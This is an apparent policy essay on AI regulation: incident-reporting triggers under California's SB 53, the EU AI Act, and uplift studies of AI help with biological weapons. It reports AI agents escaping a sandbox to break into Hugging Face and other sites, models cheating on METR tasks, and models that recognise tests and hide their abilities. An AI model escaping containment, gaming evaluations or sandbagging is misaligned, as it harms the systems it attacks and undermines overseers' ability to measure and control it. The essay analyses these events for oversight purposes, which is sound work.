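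Complete immunity would go too far, because a careless developer could escape responsibility by reporting an incident. A narrower protection could prevent the state from using the report itself against the company but still let the state sue over the conduct. Companies would still have some reason to hide an incident, but reporting it would no longer make their legal position much worse.

### Better triggers

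GovAI wants developers to report near misses, including those during training, evaluation or internal use. This would remove the need to wait for an injury. If an agent gained access to the controls of a water treatment plant and then left without changing anything, the developer would have to report it.

Deciding which events could have caused serious harm is difficult because an AI agent's next action is harder to predict than the behavior of a faulty infusion pump. A developer could claim that its agent would have stopped before doing any damage, and a regulator would have trouble proving otherwise.

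Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on how much the government and the public are likely to learn from an event. They suggest reporting events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology, or expose failures of safety and security. This standard better fits the purpose of incident reporting, and it would probably cover both the break-in and the visa applications.

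But "unexpected" needs a fixed meaning. Otherwise a developer that had seen ten escapes could call the eleventh expected, and the least careful companies would have to report the fewest incidents. An AI law could adapt the test used in drug trials and count a behaviour as unexpected if the developer's published documents had not described it. This would also give developers a reason to describe known problems publicly.

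Both triggers could produce too many reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Suppose a developer ran a million test sessions a month and its models cheated in 1% of them. If it reported each case separately, it would file 10,000 reports a month. The FDA's cancer office struggled with fewer than 18,000 urgent reports a year.

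Periodic reports suit these common events better. A developer would send figures and summaries on fixed dates, so nobody would have to prove that anything had gone wrong, and the developer would have less reason to rush its assessments before a release. SB 53 already requires large developers to send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But a company that carries out no assessments has nothing to summarise, so Arnold and Llerena want minimum requirements for the assessments themselves. California also lets a developer set a different reasonable schedule by notifying the state, while New York requires the state's agreement.

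The table applies the main proposals to three events. The third is hypothetical, and several answers depend on how a regulator would interpret the wording.

| Trigger | Hugging Face break-in | Visa applications | Escape attempt that the sandbox stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as passed | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | Probably | Probably not | Only if the model deceived its developer |
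| OpenAI's proposal | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Near misses | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, if an escape could have caused serious harm |
| Unexpected behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes, until such attempts are familiar |
| Periodic reports | Yes, but up to three months later | Yes, but up to three months later | Yes, as part of a total |

Periodic reports are too slow for an attack in progress, so a good law would also need to require urgent reports. It could, for example, require one whenever an agent reaches an outside system that its developer had not authorised it to use. Engineers can often check this from records without deciding what the agent intended or how much the risk of catastrophe had changed. Some reports would concern harmless mistakes in setting permissions, but even 100 reports a year, at $50,000 of staff time each, would cost the industry only $5 million.

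The urgent report could be a simple notice, with the details sent later. Arnold and Llerena suggest this for cases where a full report would distract engineers from containing an incident. Reporting in two stages would also address the trade associations' objection that the facts may still be unclear after 15 days. The later report should contain much more than SB 53 now requires, such as how hard it was to escape the sandbox, how long the developer took to notice, and whether there were warning signs in earlier incidents.

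GovAI recommends independent investigations for the most serious cases, along with rules about which data developers must preserve. With a legal right to examine the period before 26 June, OpenAI's investigators might have been able to explain what the company did about the warning signs in May. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face knew in July that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public did not learn whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward.

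All of these proposals depend on a developer who can report. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's rules, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Such models can run on ordinary users' machines, where their developers can't observe them. SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about models below its computing threshold, and a criminal who releases a worm won't file one. Matias and Zhang therefore call for independent incident reporting that extends beyond frontier models. Much of the information would have to come from victims and security researchers, as the first news of the Hugging Face break-in did.

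## The European Union: duties set by category, and delay from missing standards

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires tests for whole categories of AI, so regulators don't first have to show that a particular system is dangerous. Its reporting duty still depends mostly on actual harm, as California's does. OpenAI told EU officials about the Hugging Face break-in, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 or later because the technical standards that explain how to comply were not ready.

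### Tests for every hiring tool and every large model

The Act classifies an AI system as high-risk mainly by its purpose. An annex lists uses in eight areas, including recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking, policing and border control. AI used as a safety component in a product such as a lift is also high-risk if the product already needs an outside safety assessment. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually its developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must do this even if no applicant has ever complained.

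For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out this check on its own system. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, along with products that already needed an outside assessment. A provider can also decide that its system falls outside the high-risk category, for example because it only sorts incoming documents by type. The provider must write down its reasons, and it can't use this exception if the system profiles people. It doesn't need permission, however, so a regulator has to find any mistake afterwards.

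A general-purpose model has no single purpose to classify, so the Act relies on computing power. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU from the model's advanced abilities. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) operations, or 3.6 × 10²⁵. A developer can do this calculation before training starts. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times as high.

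Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if officials don't suspect a problem with a particular model.

### Rebutting the presumption

A provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In the same notice, it can argue that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. The provider must substantiate this argument, and the duties stay in place if the evidence is inconclusive or otherwise fails to convince the Commission.

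A company that trains a very large model mainly on video might rebut the presumption by showing the Commission test results in which the model does badly at biology, hacking and long-term planning. But the company would have to run those tests first, so the presumption produces evidence even when it is rebutted. Under the EPA's old powers over chemicals, by contrast, a company that ran no tests made it harder for the agency to order any.

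The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, using criteria such as test results and the number of users, but then the burden of justifying the decision is on the Commission. Six months after a designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

### The precautionary principle

EU law let officials act without waiting for proof long before anyone proposed an AI law. The EU's founding treaties make the precautionary principle a basis of environmental policy, and EU courts have extended it to public health. In a February 2000 communication, the Commission explained how officials should apply it. They should begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible and identify what remains uncertain. They should weigh the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, keep any measure proportionate and consistent with earlier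 ones, and be ready to revise it as evidence improves. They could sometimes require the producer to supply the evidence, but the Commission rejected this as a general rule.

The leading court case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers were adding the antibiotic virginiamycin to animal feed to speed up growth. In 1998 EU governments withdrew its authorisation because they feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to bacteria that infect people, which could make related human medicines useless. Pfizer, the drug's only manufacturer, pointed out that the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had not found an immediate risk to public health.

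The Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that the EU could act before scientists had fully demonstrated that a risk was real or how large it was, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk. The scientific data available at the time had to adequately support the concern. Governments could also reject their advisers' conclusion, as long as they gave scientific reasons of comparable quality.

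This resembles the "more-than-theoretical" basis for suspicion that an American court accepted in the case about EHA, except that the American court was considering a testing requirement and the European one a ban. The European standard sets a minimum for the quality of the evidence but does little to specify how probable the danger must be. Pfizer lost a product before anyone had shown that it had made any patient untreatable. That could be reasonable if farmers had other ways to fatten chickens and doctors had few other drugs, but those considerations have to be weighed under the requirement of proportionality, because the evidentiary standard does not cover them.

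An experiment in which a model helped novices with laboratory work could probably satisfy the *Pfizer* test, but speculation about what a future model might do could not. Regulators rarely have to apply such a test before the AI Act requires a developer to evaluate a model, because legislators have already imposed that duty on the whole category. The Commission needs more evidence to make a provider reduce a suspected risk, because it must first evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk.

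### What counts as a serious incident

In July 2025 the EU and China were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU has one reporting duty for high-risk systems, in Article 73 of the Act, and another for general-purpose models with systemic risk, in Article 55. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

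- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition covers much more than California's list, which has no category for discrimination and counts property damage only in catastrophic amounts. The word "indirectly" also widens it considerably. If a diagnostic system misses a tumour and a doctor who relies on it sends the patient home, the system has contributed to the harm even though the doctor made the decision.

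The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, which it opened for consultation in September 2025, limits reportable violations of fundamental rights to significant interference on a large scale, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. A hiring tool that systematically rejects people from certain regions would qualify, but one unfair rejection probably would not.

### How sure a provider must be

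Under Article 73, a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, where suspicion of a causal link is enough, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of people's rights. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

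The final deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so it can't gain time by investigating the cause slowly, as it could have under the "determination" rule that New York considered. But the definition of a serious incident includes causation, so a provider that knows a patient has died but sees no connection with its software could argue that it is not yet aware of a serious incident.

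A reasonable likelihood is also hard to establish when several systems cause harm together. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft guidance for assuming that one system causes one event. In their example, pricing algorithms at German petrol stations reacted to one another until prices rose without any explicit agreement. Each company could examine its own algorithm, find it working normally and see nothing to report.

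### The Code of Practice and near misses

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, but it doesn't set a number of days. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies the missing deadlines. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among its signatories, but Meta did not sign the Code.

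| Event | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

The Code's deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. As under Article 73, it is enough for the company to be aware of a reasonable likelihood that the model led to the harm. Until an incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks.

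Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance another way. A company that breaks a commitment in the Code does not automatically break the law. This matters for cybersecurity breaches, which the Code names but the Act's definition does not.

Both the Code and the Commission's reporting template state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies somewhat more willing to report doubtful cases, although the Commission can still investigate what they disclose. The rules do little to ensure that anyone finds out why an incident happened. GovAI points out that they do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with one another.

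The Act does not mention near misses. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds three references to them in the Code, all about a developer's own risk management. A developer must consider near misses when it identifies risks, and may have to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model because of them. After a harmless intrusion into a water plant's controls, a developer might have to rethink its safeguards, but it would not have to file an incident report unless the intrusion itself was a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Office might still learn of the event later, since signatories send it their updated model reports.

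### Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI did notify the AI Office about Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* cites Commission officials who said the company told them before it told the public. The notification doesn't settle whether OpenAI had a duty to report, because a company can report more than the law requires.

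The break-in is a natural example of a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) describes how the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's systems and downloaded its source code. The break-in fits the Act's own definition less well, because there were no reported deaths and no critical infrastructure stopped working. A lawyer could argue that stealing code seriously harms property, but would have no court decisions to rely on. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

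OpenAI found that the unreleased model carried out most of the attack, and the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Although the agents reached the real world, OpenAI intended them to stay in a sandbox. Read literally, the Act might give a developer fewer duties after an accidental escape than during a planned field trial.

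The Commission rejects this reading. It told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers must manage systemic risks from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* The duty to notify the Commission about large models supports this view, because it can arise before training is complete and would make little sense if providers had no duties before release.

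Others question the Commission's position. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, which mainly concerns products that companies put on the market.

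The other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, may strengthen the Commission's case. The exemption covers only work done before release, so it would not protect OpenAI's use of Sol if the company was already offering that model in Europe. The break-in was probably reportable. The argument is strong under the Code, which OpenAI chose to sign, but weaker under the Act, where it depends on reading the definition broadly and the exemption narrowly.

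OpenAI does not seem to report everything that might qualify. In May its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and independent researchers made this public in September. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report. OpenAI says the agents did harmless tasks and collected public information. It says it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

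Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported an episode in which agents turned a German wiki for programmers into a message board, making more than 15,000 edits. Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* states that a Commission spokesman confirmed a report from OpenAI on 7 September. Euractiv wrote 11 days later that the company had not reported the episode. Hennis thinks the episode would not obviously have met the Act's definition anyway.

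### Waiting for standards

Delaying the rules for high-risk systems did not require anyone to dispute the evidence of danger. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but does not say what error rate is acceptable in software that screens job applicants. Technical standards are meant to supply such details. If a company follows an official EU standard, its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

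The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that date and announced exceptional measures in autumn 2025 to speed up the work, according to Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*. The Commission was also late with its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026) reports that the Commission was consulting on a draft until 23 June 2026, less than six weeks before most of the rules were due to apply.

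In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Under the part on AI, the high-risk rules would have started only after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, or on a final date at the latest. Parliament and the national governments preferred fixed dates. Their negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, and the amendments became law before the original August deadline.

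| | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | Six months after confirmation, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

The proposal's trigger was unusual because it would have depended on evidence that companies had the means to comply. Companies supply many of the experts who write technical standards, so the businesses bound by the law could have influenced when it began. Fixed dates remove the incentive to delay the standards and let everyone plan, but the same problem may return if the standards are still unfinished in December 2027.

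### The argument over postponement

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Without standards, a company would have to guess what "appropriate" meant, pay lawyers and engineers to act on the guess, and perhaps redesign its product when the standard appeared. Small companies could least afford to do the work twice. Some makers of biometric systems would also have needed an outside assessment only because no standard existed.

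Opponents replied that the standards were always voluntary and that companies had known the requirements since 2024. The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards bodies are late. Later standards would not help people harmed during the delay, such as job applicants whom a faulty system rejects. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities warned that postponement could affect fundamental rights, and asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties.

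The delay will also have permanent effects. Most high-risk systems that companies put on the market before the new dates are exempt from the rules unless their design later changes significantly. Every extra month adds to the number of exempt systems. The exemption also gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid major improvements afterwards.

By the summer of 2026 the case for postponing conformity assessments was fairly good, since it is hard to check a system against a requirement that nobody has made specific. The case for postponing simpler duties was weaker, because a company doesn't need a technical standard to keep records of what its system did or to report that someone died. But the duty to report incidents under Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so postponing the rules that define those systems appears to postpone the reports as well. The EU could have collected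 incident reports while it waited, and the standards bodies would have learned from them which failures were common.

The omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in place, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes. Those duties did not depend on CEN and CENELEC, because the Code of Practice gave companies a way to show compliance in the meantime. Independent experts drafted the code in less than a year, about two months behind schedule.

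### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers of advanced models about security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission has to state the purpose and legal basis of a request, but it does not need evidence that the model is dangerous to send one. If the answers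 are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests for information covered whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

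A low evidentiary standard is of limited use to a regulator that lacks staff or access. The AI Office has about 125 employees, and The Next Web reported that the unit responsible for enforcing these rules had 36 people when the new powers began. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export control orders, and that an unnamed EU official admitted this could happen again. Tips from insiders may partly make up for these shortages. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a new channel that lets engineers and contractors report violations anonymously, which could reveal incidents that a company has decided not to report.

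The Commission's strongest power, having a model withdrawn from the EU market, is poorly suited to accidents during testing because a model still under test isn't on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut down the model and was now using another. He suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they can require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

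## Biological misuse: setting a threshold when the harm has not been observed

Biological weapons are the hardest case for any evidentiary standard because a deliberately started pandemic could kill millions of people, but nobody has publicly documented a biological attack that AI made possible. Researchers can't test the danger directly, so they question the models or watch volunteers attempt harmless substitutes for the real work. The largest laboratory trial so far used models from mid-2025 and found no statistically significant benefit from AI, but it was too small to exclude a doubling of the success rate. In 2025, leading developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help amateurs develop biological weapons.

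### No attacks to count

Terrorists have rarely used biological weapons. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND report by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), cites a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years. Only 36 (0.017%) were biological, and those killed an average of 0.25 people each.

This record is weak evidence about AI, because capable chatbots have been public for only about four years. By the rule of three, four years without an AI-assisted attack exclude only rates above about 0.75 attacks a year. Even this bound assumes that the models of 2022 were as dangerous as those of 2026.

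Some people do seem to seek AI help with biological weapons. Anthropic disrupted five cases in which users' work with its Claude models could have supported biological weapons development, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026). But the company can count only the misuse it detects, and some of the research also had legitimate uses, so the number of cases doesn't measure the danger. Waiting for a successful attack would be an especially bad way to get better evidence, since even the first attack could be catastrophic.

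### Question sets, experiments and forecasts

Developers often start with question sets, which take few enough resources to run on every new model. One widely used set has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% without human help.

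A low score is fairly good evidence that a model can't coach an amateur, because a coach has to know the answers. A high score is much weaker evidence that it can, because the amateur still has to ask the right questions, notice mistakes and do the work by hand. According to METR (2026), low scores helped companies rule out danger until models began to outperform experts on most of these tests. Each test is also narrow. SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the virology set, explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that it aims to measure one specific capability at a time and then combine the tests.

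Uplift studies measure marginal risk more directly. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI, which makes the two groups similar in other respects, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI. In some studies, participants write a plan, which experts score. In others, they carry out harmless laboratory tasks, which also test whether they can do the practical work.

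Experts can estimate what no experiment measures, such as how many people would attempt an attack, but they can be badly wrong. Before the results of the largest laboratory trial came out, forecasters expected 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those without it to complete the core tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the actual rates were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it.

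In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Nobody can check that estimate against data, but any threshold based on uplift depends on a similar estimate of how uplift changes risk. The forecasts moved closer together after people saw the completed trial's results and one another's answers, which shows that evidence can reduce disagreement, though people can also agree on a wrong answer.

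### Uplift studies since 2024

RAND ran one of the first controlled studies, using models from summer 2023. Mouton and colleagues gave 12 teams of three people up to seven weeks to write a plan for a hypothetical biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models. Experts scored the plans for viability on a nine-point scale, and the teams with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). One of the models refused many detailed questions, so the results partly reflect its safeguards.

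In a larger study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024), OpenAI had 50 biology experts and 50 students answer written questions, half of each group with help from GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25.

Neither difference was significant after OpenAI corrected for making many comparisons. Testing 20 comparisons at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average even if nothing had an effect, so the correction raises the standard of evidence for each. OpenAI noted that the result would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction. It also warned that in this field a false negative may be much more harmful than a false positive.

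Laboratory studies came later. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten staff members who had no laboratory experience. A group that small can help researchers improve a trial's design, but can't give a reliable estimate of the effect.

Hong and colleagues then ran the largest public trial, with 153 novices, for the research non-profit Active Site. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Nobody taught the participants the methods, and assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

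Two other 2026 studies used written or computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on question sets and computer tasks and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy was only about 17% with AI, compared with 5% without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reported an Amazon study in which 527 people wrote plans for attacks with different kinds of weapon. The study found no "material" uplift in biology.

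| Study | Participants | Result with AI | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, written plans | 12 teams | 0.22 points lower out of 9 | 95% interval from about 1.2 lower to 0.8 higher (calculated from the reported scores) |
| OpenAI, written answers | 100 | 0.88 points higher out of 10 for experts, 0.25 for students | Not significant after correction |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, computer tasks | 57 | 4.16 times as accurate | 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87 |
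| Hong and colleagues, laboratory tasks | 153 | 0.79 times the success rate | 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Gupta and colleagues, written plans | 139 in biology | No material uplift | Below a threshold set in advance |

The one clearly positive result came from computer tasks, which suggests that AI helps novices answer questions more than it helps them do laboratory work. But the studies used different models, tasks and scoring rules, so they can't show whether uplift has grown since 2024.

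### What a null result can hide

In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Dividing one success rate by the other gives a ratio of 0.79. To find out how much of this could be chance, statisticians use the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of approximately

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction on the log scale. Dividing and multiplying 0.79 by e^(1.96 × 0.65), or about 3.6, converts this to a range from 0.22 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62.

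At the upper end of the range, AI would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, and at the lower end it would cut the rate to less than 2%. The range is wide because only nine people succeeded. If 12 people had succeeded with AI and 5 without it, the success rate with AI would have been 2.4 times the rate without it, but the result would have narrowly missed significance at the 5% level on the test the trial used.

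The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, which would have made 75 people per group sufficient. The tasks proved harder than expected, and at the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (roughly a rise from 6.6% to 12.3%). By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate would require about 320 people per group. If AI made no difference, an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling would require about 460 per group.

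The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but they may have been less wrong about AI's relative effect. Their forecasts of 27% and 12% imply a ratio of 2.25, which lies inside the trial's interval.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, participants with AI were more likely to reach the step. A statistical model that combined all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says there was probably no large effect, but that a larger sample would be needed to measure the size precisely. "No significant uplift"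 accurately describes the main result, but it does not mean that AI had no effect.

### "Cannot rule out" and "has been shown"

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 Standard, which has stronger protections against theft and against misuse for weapons development. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these protections, but it "could not rule out the need" because Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests. OpenAI and Google also added precautions that year for much the same reason, according to the Hindustan Times.

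The two standards can lead to opposite decisions on the same data. Suppose a regulator decides that a doubling of amateurs' success rate would be dangerous. If the standard is evidence that a model is dangerous, the whole confidence interval has to lie above 2. If the standard is that danger can't be ruled out, only the upper end has to be above 2. The interval from 0.24 to 2.62 meets only the second standard, so the developer would have to add safeguards under that standard but would have no duty to act under the first.

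The choice also affects what kind of study a developer wants to run, because small studies produce wide intervals. A developer can benefit from a study too small to find anything if the regulator has to show danger. If the developer has to rule danger out, that study counts against the developer, who then has a reason to pay for a larger one. The EU's presumption about large models creates a similar incentive.

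The decision rule from earlier helps justify the weaker standard for safeguards. If safeguards cost $20 million and an attack would cost $100 billion (both invented figures), the safeguards are worthwhile once the probability that they would prevent an attack exceeds about 0.02%. But safeguards have drawbacks beyond their engineering cost. METR points out that filters can wrongly refuse scientists' questions, which will matter more as AI becomes more useful to science.

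A "cannot rule out" standard can also become impossible to satisfy, since no study can exclude every conceivable effect. If the regulator required developers to exclude an uplift of even 10%, clearing a harmless model would take a trial with tens of thousands of people, assuming the success rates Hong and colleagues observed. A workable rule has to state the size of effect that matters and how confidently a developer must exclude it. Anthropic's decision was more defensible than the phrase alone suggests because it also relied on rising test scores.

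### What the companies' rules require

Anthropic explained at the time that its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure was necessary, so the precaution was the company's choice. Gupta and colleagues reviewed the main developers' published frameworks and conclude that most of them describe a dangerous model in more demanding terms. The model must give non-experts expert-level instruction, enable them to produce and use a weapon reliably, and provide a "material" uplift, meaning one that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. These criteria are closer to requiring that a model has been shown to be dangerous.

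Amazon's study defined these terms numerically before collecting data. For uplift to count as material, AI had to improve some measure of the plans by at least 10% of that measure's scale, and the improvement had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The improvement also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one.

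Fixing the threshold in advance stops a company from moving it after seeing an inconvenient result. Because the model exceeded the threshold for radiological weapons, Amazon added safeguards and repeated the test, which the model passed. But requiring two significant results makes false negatives more likely. If a real effect had a 60% chance of reaching significance in each comparison, and the two were independent, it would reach significance in both only 36% of the time. The biology result therefore shows that the evidence fell short of Amazon's threshold, but it doesn't rule out a 10% improvement.

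Companies now restrict some AI capabilities without waiting for an uplift study to show they are dangerous. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities and monitor how people use their accounts. A biologist who passes the checks can get help that an anonymous user can't, so wrongly classing a capability as dangerous does less harm.

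### Why tests may understate the danger

Testers can miss an ability if they don't know how to draw it out of the model, a problem known as weak elicitation. On the virology questions, novices with AI help scored 28%, about half what the best models scored alone. The novices often failed to get, or to recognise, answers that a model could give. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded a picture to the model. A determined attacker might spend longer learning to use the model well.

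Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. It adds that a model can be more capable when software lets it plan and use other tools. A trial of novices with ordinary chatbots tests neither possibility.

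Results go out of date quickly too. METR counted four new frontier models released during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, SecureBio and RAND's analysis of the participants' conversations. They found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models were more accurate. This weakens the trial as evidence about current models, although better advice might still not lead to more successful laboratory work.

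Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that models are getting better at telling tests from real use, which makes this problem worse. A model that recognises a test could give deliberately poor answers, or refuse requests that it would help with elsewhere. In the earlier example of 10,000 models, a model that passed the test had only a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognised it and hid their abilities, that chance would rise to 1.1%. Adding questions wouldn't solve this, because the model could recognise those too.

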